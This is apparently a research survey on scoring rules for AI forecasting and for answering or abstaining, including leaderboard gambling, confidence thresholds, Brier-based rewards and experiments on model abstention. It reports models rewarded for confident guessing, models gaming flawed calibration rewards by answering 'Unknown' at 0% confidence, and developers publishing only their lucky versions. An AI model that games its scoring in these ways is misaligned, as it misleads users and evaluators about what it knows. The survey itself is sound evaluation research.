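Paleka and colleagues warn that an AI developer could gamble on a single event that affects many questions. In their example, a system in September 2024 faces questions about American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster averages over both outcomes of the presidential election, while a gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if that candidate had won. Suppose the two candidates are equally likely to win, and each event in the questions has an 80% chance under one and a 20% chance under the other. The honest forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The gambler's forecast of 80% averages 0.16 after a correct guess and 0.52 after a wrong one. Gambling scores worse on average but gives an even chance of finishing far ahead.

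Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who structured answers "to maximize my probability of winning" and avoided forecasts that many rivals were likely to share. Bot makers may have a similar reason to differ from their rivals. According to Metaculus, the top ten respondents in the spring 2026 survey of bot makers all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, so their errors probably overlap.

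But there is no direct evidence that bot makers exaggerate their bots' forecasts to rank higher, and a limited search found none who described doing so. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current systems use such strategies, partly because the systems' answers to related questions are not very consistent.

The best evidence on what developers do comes from a Metaculus survey of 39 bot makers, 29 of them prize winners, after the fall 2025 tournament. Of the winners, 38% capped their bots' forecasts at a set minimum and maximum. Among winners, capping had a correlation of 0.48 with the tournament score, the strongest of any feature in the survey. Some of that strength may be luck, since the survey covered many features, and developers who set a cap may also be more careful in other ways.

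The log score explains why a cap might help. Raising a forecast from 95% to 99% gains about 4 points if the event happens and loses about 161 if it does not, so it raises the expected score only if the chance of being wrong is below 2.5%. A bot that occasionally misreads a question, or mistakes an open question for a settled one, may be wrong more often than that even when it reports 99%. A developer who sets a cap for this reason makes the forecast more honest by correcting the bot's overconfidence, and would be hedging only if they believed the higher number.

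A leaderboard can still favor overconfident systems even if nobody intends it, because the luckiest of hundreds of biased models is likely to finish near the top. Developers who enter several versions improve their odds further, as Landgraf did by submitting two Kaggle entries. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing systems over several separate periods, each with its own major uncertainties, because a system that gambles is unlikely to guess right every time. ForecastBench publishes every set of forecasts a day after submission, so researchers could check whether its leaders become less accurate in later rounds and whether their most confident forecasts explain the decline.

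## Scoring rules for AI systems that may decline to answer

A model with no relevant information can answer 50% on a yes-or-no forecasting question, but on a factual question, such as somebody's birthday, it has to name a date or decline. Whether guessing or declining gives the higher expected score depends on how the test scores wrong answers and blanks.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention scores 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to earn

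p − L(1 − p)

by answering. This is above 0 only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is the confidence threshold, t. If wrong answers cost nothing, the threshold is 0% and any guess is worth making. The exam rule that takes off a quarter of a point sets it at 20%. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points set it at 50%, 75% and 90%.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits this kind of rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on recognition errors. A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for an abstention. If t is 0.75, a model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

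### Three models on the same test

Suppose three models take a test of 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 83% | 100% |
| Score with L = 1 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Score with L = 9 | −300 | −40 | 10 |

Model A has the highest overall accuracy, and Model C has the highest accuracy on the questions it attempts. Model B scores best when the penalty is 1 point, and Model C when it is 9 points. More generally, A scores best if the penalty L is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 4, and C if it is above 4.

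A, B and C could all be the same model with different instructions. Suppose the model is certain of 10 answers, has an 80% chance of being right on another 50 questions, and has a 25% chance on the remaining 40. If it answers everything, it should get about 60 right, like A. If it skips the 40 hardest questions, it should do as well as B, and if it answers only when certain, it will match C. The ranking would then reflect only how readily each one answers, not how much it knows.

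Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a convenient version of the score, with 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. This is the same rule with every score multiplied by 1 − t. On this scale, the average score is

coverage × (accuracy on attempted questions − t)

At a 50% threshold, B scores 0.6 × (0.83 − 0.5), or about 0.2, while C scores only 0.05 despite perfect accuracy because it answers so few questions. Terven and colleagues add that the rule creates an incentive to abstain at the right time but doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

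### The case against right-or-wrong grading

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues (2025), three of them at OpenAI, argue that language models guess partly because most tests set L at 0. Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. Some arise when a model first learns to imitate text, because it can't infer arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, from patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

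Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers judge it largely by accuracy. Under right-or-wrong grading, an abstention always scores 0, while any answer that might be right has a positive expected score. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore, on average, an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when unsure.

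The group checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help much gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may score below a partly false answer.

They think adding one more test for hallucinations would not help much, because a cautious model would still lose on all the others. Better models would not remove the problem either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, points out that some real-world questions are unanswerable, however capable the model.

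*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, reports a test of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank | Right when told never to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |

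On accuracy, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini despite making almost four times as many errors. A penalty of just a tenth of a point per error would reverse the order. When both models were instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got slightly more right, so o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often.

This shows that grading by accuracy rewards guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models is caused by such grading. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most of these questions, so a developer can evidently resist the incentive to train models that guess.

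A second experiment tested whether developers would have a reason to adopt a technique that reduces errors. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared the two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This lowered the accuracy of all four models by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the technique. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it raised all four scores by 0.07 to 0.23 points per question.

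### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the question itself. For a 75% threshold, the instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) They want to add such instructions to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems.

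Some exams for people have long penalized wrong answers, and candidates know the penalty in advance. Examples include India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Stating the threshold also removes the need to agree on a single penalty. The harm from a wrong answer depends on who is asking and why, so developers would be unlikely to agree on one figure. If each question includes its own threshold, the figure can be arbitrary, or even random, and the same model can still do well at every setting. The model in the three-way example could answer everything when errors carry no penalty, skip the 40 hardest questions when an error loses one point, and answer only when certain when an error loses nine. If it didn't know the rule, it would have to use one policy throughout and would score worse under some of the penalties.

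Kalai and colleagues reran their experiment with the rule stated, and the technique for reducing errors then improved the scores of all four models, even when errors carried no penalty. The no-penalty result is weaker than it looks, because for that case they changed the technique so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Unlike the original, that version could hardly reduce accuracy.

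They also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model might follow the rule when a test states it but still guess when a customer asks the same question without giving a threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents, deducts 4 points for an error. This sets the threshold at 80%, but the products aren't told the penalty or the threshold. The test therefore measures how cautious they are as sold, whereas a test that states the rule measures whether a model can adjust.

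Penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key, so high thresholds require very accurate keys. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. If the key marks the true answer wrong on 6.5% of questions, a model that knows every true answer would still get 93.5% under right-or-wrong grading. With a 95% threshold, where an error loses 19 points, the same model would average −0.3 points per question, which is less than the zero it would get by leaving the whole test blank.

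Sorting replies into right, wrong and blank is also crude, because a reply may be a tentative answer such as "I would guess 1912", a range or a question about what the user means. Graders have to decide which of these count as abstentions, and the choice can greatly change the measured abstention rate. For one model that Moon tested, a language model acting as grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a simple search of the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure" counted 1%. Ravikumar would also exclude safety refusals from these scores, since a model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may be able to do so.

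### The link to the Brier score

A test can avoid choosing a single threshold by averaging over all of them. Suppose a model gives an answer and states a confidence q that it is right. The organizer counts the answer as given at every threshold below q and as withheld at every threshold above it. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the scale that Terven and colleagues use, the model earns c − t at each threshold below q and nothing above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, that comes to

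cq − q²/2

Since c is either 0 or 1, c² equals c, and the expression can be rewritten as

c/2 − (q − c)²/2

The term (q − c)² is the Brier score of the stated confidence. The model gets half a point if its answer is right, and loses half its Brier score whether the answer is right or wrong. At a stated confidence of 80%, a right answer earns 0.48 points and a wrong one loses 0.32.

The model can't change c by stating a different confidence, so, like a forecaster, it scores best on average by reporting its confidence honestly. If it has probability p of being right and says so, its expected score is p²/2. This rises with p, so the model also does best to give the answer it thinks most likely.

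The half point for a correct answer matters because a language model, unlike a forecaster, chooses the statement it is judged on. Under the Brier score alone, the model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Kalai and colleagues make the same objection to the calibration measure reported by Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. Under the averaged threshold score, that model would earn 0, the same as for leaving the question blank.

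As Moon notes, earlier work had shown that proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold scores, with different weights on the thresholds giving different rules. If the organizer averages the original version, with 1 point for a correct answer and −L for a wrong one, across thresholds, a right answer earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q), which has no lower limit. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence then loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.49 under the other version. The two versions create the same incentive at any single threshold, but when an organizer combines several thresholds, choosing between them is much like choosing between the Brier and log scores.

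A test with only a few thresholds gives a coarser incentive. With thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, a model that is 55% sure and one that is 70% sure should both answer at the first two and abstain at the last two, so the combined score is proper but not strictly proper.

### How current benchmarks score blanks

The table gives the points for wrong answers and blanks on several tests in use in 2025 and 2026, where a correct answer earns 1 point.

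| Test | Wrong answer | Blank | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| SimpleQA, when developers report accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Anthropic's "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| AA-Omniscience | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Document-search test in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | −4 | 0 | 80% |

SimpleQA was designed to distinguish errors from blanks, and its paper suggests a penalty for errors, but developers often report only accuracy. The paper also defines an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up successor with 1,000 questions, uses the F-score as its main measure. An extra answer raises the expected F-score if its chance of being right exceeds about half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains from any guess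 with better than a 20% chance of being right. The threshold is lowest for the weakest models and never exceeds 50%.

AA-Omniscience is a set of 6,000 difficult questions from the company Artificial Analysis, on subjects such as law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the main index as the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Partly correct answers, such as "25" when the true figure is 24.8, count the same as blanks. The prompt, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer but doesn't state the penalty, so a model can't work out from it that the confidence threshold for answering is 50%.

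Only 3 of the 36 models in the November 2025 launch results scored above 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. The table shows how the models' ranking depends on the penalty. Its last three columns are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Index (L = 1) | Score with L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
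| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 | −159 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | −89 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | −71 |
| Abstaining every time | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Every row except Haiku would rank first of the four under some scoring rule. Haiku would score below blanket abstention whenever the penalty for an error is one point or more. On questions this hard, these models were wrong too often for their answers to be worth having at those penalties, but this is little evidence that a blank answer sheet is useful.

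Some tests report abstention separately instead of including it in a single score. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered 38.8% of questions correctly, but Llama gave false answers on 30% and Gemma on almost 59%, because Llama abstained more. The paper also reports that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, and describes this as a serious limit on their usefulness. Separate figures let readers apply their own penalty, but also let developers advertise whichever figure suits them best.

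### How ranking brings guessing back

Answering only when confidence exceeds L/(1 + L) gives an entrant the highest average score, but an entrant who wants first place may do better by ignoring that threshold. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 point, and ten questions remain. The entrant has a 40% chance on each and needs 2 more points to win. Each answer loses 0.2 points on average, so an entrant following the threshold would abstain on all ten and fail to win. Answering all ten wins if at least six are right, which happens about 17% of the time.

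Answering only four of the ten gives a slightly better chance of winning, 18%. In both cases, the entrant guesses for the same reason that a forecaster who is behind extremizes.

An entrant in the lead has the opposite incentive. Suppose it is 1 point ahead of a rival who has finished, and has a 60% chance of answering each of the ten remaining questions correctly. Answering them all would add an average of 2 points to its score but carry a 17% chance of losing the contest, while leaving them blank would guarantee a win. A language model seldom has access to its rivals' scores during a test, but its developer can check the leaderboard beforehand and adjust how readily the model abstains.

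Long tests make such gambles much less attractive. Guessing on 100 questions, with a 40% chance of being right on each, earns the 20 points needed to win less than 0.01% of the time. On AA-Omniscience, a model that guessed on 1,000 extra questions with the same 40% chance would expect to lose about 3.3 points on the index. If the guesses are independent, luck would typically change that loss by only half a point.

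### Whether the model or its developer is strategic

A human forecaster who guesses to win a prize both chooses the guess and collects the money. A language model produces the answer, but its developer gets the customers and publicity that come with a high rank. The developer also decides how to train the model, what instructions to give it and which version to release.

Ravikumar separates three stages at which incentives apply: training, the choice of which model to release, and the design of the finished product. A benchmark's scoring rule directly affects the model only if the developer also trains on the benchmark. GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, is often used for both training and evaluation. Training on it typically rewards a correct number and gives nothing for declining to answer. Ravikumar cites an experiment in which such training made a model more likely to try to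 use software tools that were not available, although the math problems involved no tools. The model may have learned a general habit of always producing something, but the result could have other causes.

At the second stage, a developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest accuracy will tend to keep one that guesses, even if no version is being strategic. Good Judgment Open's rankings may have favored high early forecasts in the same way. Ravikumar therefore considers better benchmarks necessary but not sufficient, since they can't fix the third stage, where the harm from an error depends on how people use the product.

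Developers can also be strategic about which scores they publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous answers. They found that a few companies could test many versions in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the best score will be about two standard deviations too high on average.

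Chatbot Arena doesn't penalize wrong answers, but the same practice would weaken the penalty on a test that did. If a model has a 40% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, and right answers earn 1 point while wrong answers lose 1, a version that answers everything has an expected score of −20. It has only a 1.7% chance of beating a version that leaves the test blank and scores 0. If a developer tries 27 versions whose guesses are independent, the chance that at least one beats the blank version is about 37%. Versions of the same model would share many guesses, so the real figure would be lower.

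Raising the penalty would make such luck rarer, but the organizer still wouldn't know how many versions the developer had discarded. Publishing every submission would reveal that number, provided the developer can't run the same questions in private. Retesting the winner on new questions works even if the developer can run the original ones in private, because the expected score of a version chosen for its lucky guesses would again be −20.

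## Experiments on whether language models respond to the cost of a wrong answer

A penalty for wrong answers reduces guessing only if the model responds to it. To do so, the model must estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the confidence threshold the penalty implies. Researchers have tested whether models do this when the prompt states the scoring rule, and whether training can teach them to.

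### Raising the penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer and let them answer or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The models included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

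A model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 9% if the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1, but that threshold rises to 99% if the penalty is 100. The models answered almost everything at every penalty. Their accuracy and stated confidence also hardly changed, so neither more accurate answers nor higher stated confidence justified answering at the higher penalties.

On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%. At that confidence, answering would lose an average of 2.6 points per question when the penalty for a wrong answer is 10. Across penalties of 10 or more, its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

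Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever internal estimate affects its decisions.

### Whether confidence affects abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Then they asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option.

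GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those it had been less confident about the first time. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or any other feature the researchers measured.

Abstaining reduced GPT-4o's correct answers from 63.7% of the questions to 30.0%, and its wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4%. It gave up about 34 correct answers per 100 questions to avoid 23 errors. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, this raises the score only when an error loses more than about 1.5 points. The prompt had encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

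Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention by altering Gemma's internal activity. They calculated the average difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while Gemma responded to 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of them when its activity was shifted furthest toward low confidence, and on 7.0% when it was shifted furthest toward high confidence. This is good evidence of a causal link, but the researchers had defined high confidence partly by a low probability of abstaining, so the intervention may also have acted on abstention directly.

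They then told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have kept answering until the threshold reached 80%, but it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma barely responded to the same prompt, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

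These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. A model can use its confidence to decide which questions to skip without skipping more of them when the penalty for errors rises. For example, a model that always abstains below 60% confidence would show a strong link between confidence and abstention but would not respond to the penalty.

The tasks also differed. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold as a percentage and told the models that abstaining meant getting advice from a model that knew the answers. The models in the other study had to work out the threshold from the penalty and got nothing for abstaining. Moon describes an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues in which models made better choices when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Part of the difficulty may therefore be working out what the penalty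 implies.

### Stating the threshold

Moon tested whether models follow a stated threshold or merely abstain more when the prompt mentions abstention. The main test used 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The prompt gave the threshold and offered that much credit for abstaining. In half the conditions, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rate on 500 short factual questions.

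| Prompt | No threshold | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a large effect, while raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. Across five thresholds, the average model made inconsistent decisions on 13.5% of the questions, such as declining at one threshold but answering at a higher one.

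An abstention rate of 93% leaves little room for an increase. But four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the added line, also increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points. A model that abstained at every threshold because it gave nearly all of its answers less than a 50% chance of being right would have badly underestimated its accuracy. When Moon used the models' own judgments of their answers, corrected against the answer key, to choose which answers to submit at the 50% threshold, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right.

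Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by answering nothing. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, dates from December 2025. A limited search found no test of this kind on the strongest models of late 2026.

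### Why models fail to abstain

A model may answer too often because it estimates its chance of being right poorly, or because it fails to act on a good estimate. Wang and colleagues help to separate these explanations by also calculating what each model would have scored if a simple program had applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence. The table gives scores for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, adjusted for the size of the penalty and averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Abstaining every time scores 0.

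| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the program's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning mode) | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

The improvement in the last column shows how much the models lost by not acting on their stated confidence. This accounted for nearly all of GPT-5-nano's loss. Any remaining loss is due to overconfidence, since a model with accurate confidence would not lose points on average under the correct threshold. Gemini 3 Flash still had a third of its original loss, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 50 percentage points.

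GPT-5-nano could pass this test just by stating low confidence on most questions, without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The threshold was at least 91%, so a model that usually states about 50% confidence would abstain on nearly everything.

Moon showed models their own answers, told them the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to submit it, so the models did not have to judge their own accuracy. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold for submitting and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 small models averaged 0.04. Some of them gave their own judgment about as much weight as the probability they were told, which complicates the result. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made them abstain only about 3 percentage points more often.

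Training under a different rule can cause both problems, by making a model overconfident or by teaching it to answer regardless of its confidence. In a preliminary experiment, Terven and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-14B with either right-or-wrong grading or the threshold rule, then scored both under the threshold rule on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The version trained under the threshold rule averaged 0.03 points per question, and the other averaged −0.13.

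### Training models on the threshold rule

Terven and colleagues' main experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several replies to a question and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. They trained Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%. They compared this with two methods that left the model unchanged and decided separately whether to show its answers. The first, a filter, used the original model's calibrated judgment of whether an answer was right. The second used a "selector", a copy of the model trained to recognize correct answers.

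| Method | Questions answered (TriviaQA) | Errors among answers (TriviaQA) | Average score (TriviaQA) | Average score (NQ-Open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold stated | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best version trained by reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Original model with filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Original model with selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
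| Abstaining every time | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning made the model more cautious but did not teach it to follow the stated threshold. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions it answered by only 2 percentage points. The reduction was about the same for a version whose training reward ignored the threshold.

One possible reason is that this kind of training compares a model's replies to the same question. If every reply is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. The model can learn about the penalty for wrong answers only when some of its replies are abstentions.

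The selector clearly outperformed the other methods on TriviaQA, but on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, every method did worse than abstaining. The grading may be partly responsible, because it required an exact match with a listed answer. A partial review found 40 replies that the grader had wrongly marked as errors. Correcting them barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA and brought its score on NQ-Open closer to zero.

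Training can also make a model abstain far too much. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K with different penalties for errors. The model initially got about 70% of the problems right, so answering every problem would break even at a penalty of 2.34 points. With penalties below the break-even point, the trained model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. With four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

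At that penalty, which sets the threshold at about 90%, abstaining on everything was better than answering everything. But the best policy would have been to keep answering the problems the model reliably solved.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how such a collapse can happen in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If answering loses points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer in general, even when it can solve the question. Once the model rarely answers, it has few chances to learn that some answers would earn points. Developers often add a term to the reward to keep a model close to its original behavior, but the effect of this term weakens at the same rate. The average reward rises toward zero, so the training appears to be working.

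They prove this for simplified models and acknowledge that ordinary language models don't meet some of the proof's assumptions. But in their experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering within ten training steps, even on questions it could still solve. A single run with a larger model eventually recovered.

Che and colleagues also found that a common training method can erase the effect of the developer's choice of penalty. The method rescales the rewards within each group of replies to a question. If a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, the rescaling keeps only the sign of that answer's reward. A 9-point penalty then has the same effect as a 1-point penalty, and the confidence threshold for answering drops from 90% to 50%.

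Penalizing unnecessary abstentions is one remedy. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined many more of them and its accuracy on them fell sharply. A 1-point penalty worked better than a half-point penalty. This method requires the developer to know which questions are answerable. It also tests something slightly different, because a question can have an answer that the model is unlikely to know.

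*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a developer who trains a model with a fixed penalty for errors generally has to retrain it when errors become more or less serious. Moon tried to avoid this by training OLMo 3 on examples with confidence thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At a 75% threshold, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to more than 93%. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions at higher thresholds, as it should, but the added sentence still undid the abstention.

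### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to train a model to answer every question and state its confidence, and let its users choose the threshold. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave the model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the Brier score of its stated confidence. This is twice the threshold rule's score averaged over all thresholds, so the model again does best to give its most likely answer and state its confidence honestly.

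They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. The table compares the original model with versions trained with and without the Brier term. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last two columns show averages across six other sets of questions.

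| Model | Accuracy (HotPotQA) | Calibration error (HotPotQA) | Accuracy (other sets) | Calibration error (other sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotPotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the other sets, rewarding only correctness made calibration worse, while adding the Brier term roughly halved the original error. The remaining gap of 21 points is still large for anyone who wants to set a threshold of 90%.

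The relative weight of correctness and calibration in the reward can affect whether a model tries to answer hard questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with several versions of the reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus twice the Brier score, a model that reports its true probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, so the model earns more by giving up on those questions.

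The table shows the resulting accuracy on a similarly modified version of HotPotQA.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier term, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. With the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with such flawed rewards might reply "Unknown" and state 0% confidence. Doubling the Brier term had almost no effect on accuracy on one set of math problems but reduced it to nearly zero on another.

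Che and colleagues recommend the same combination of correctness and a proper score, with a separate program applying the threshold afterwards. In their experiments, this method improved accuracy and calibration and led the model to answer more questions. Because the model states a confidence for every question, it can't avoid the training signal by abstaining. A user can also change the threshold without retraining the model.

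The separate threshold depends on accurate confidence estimates. Moon calibrated the small models' judgments on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. With a 75% threshold, the models answered 29% of the questions, but so many of these answers were wrong that the models scored worse than if they had answered nothing.
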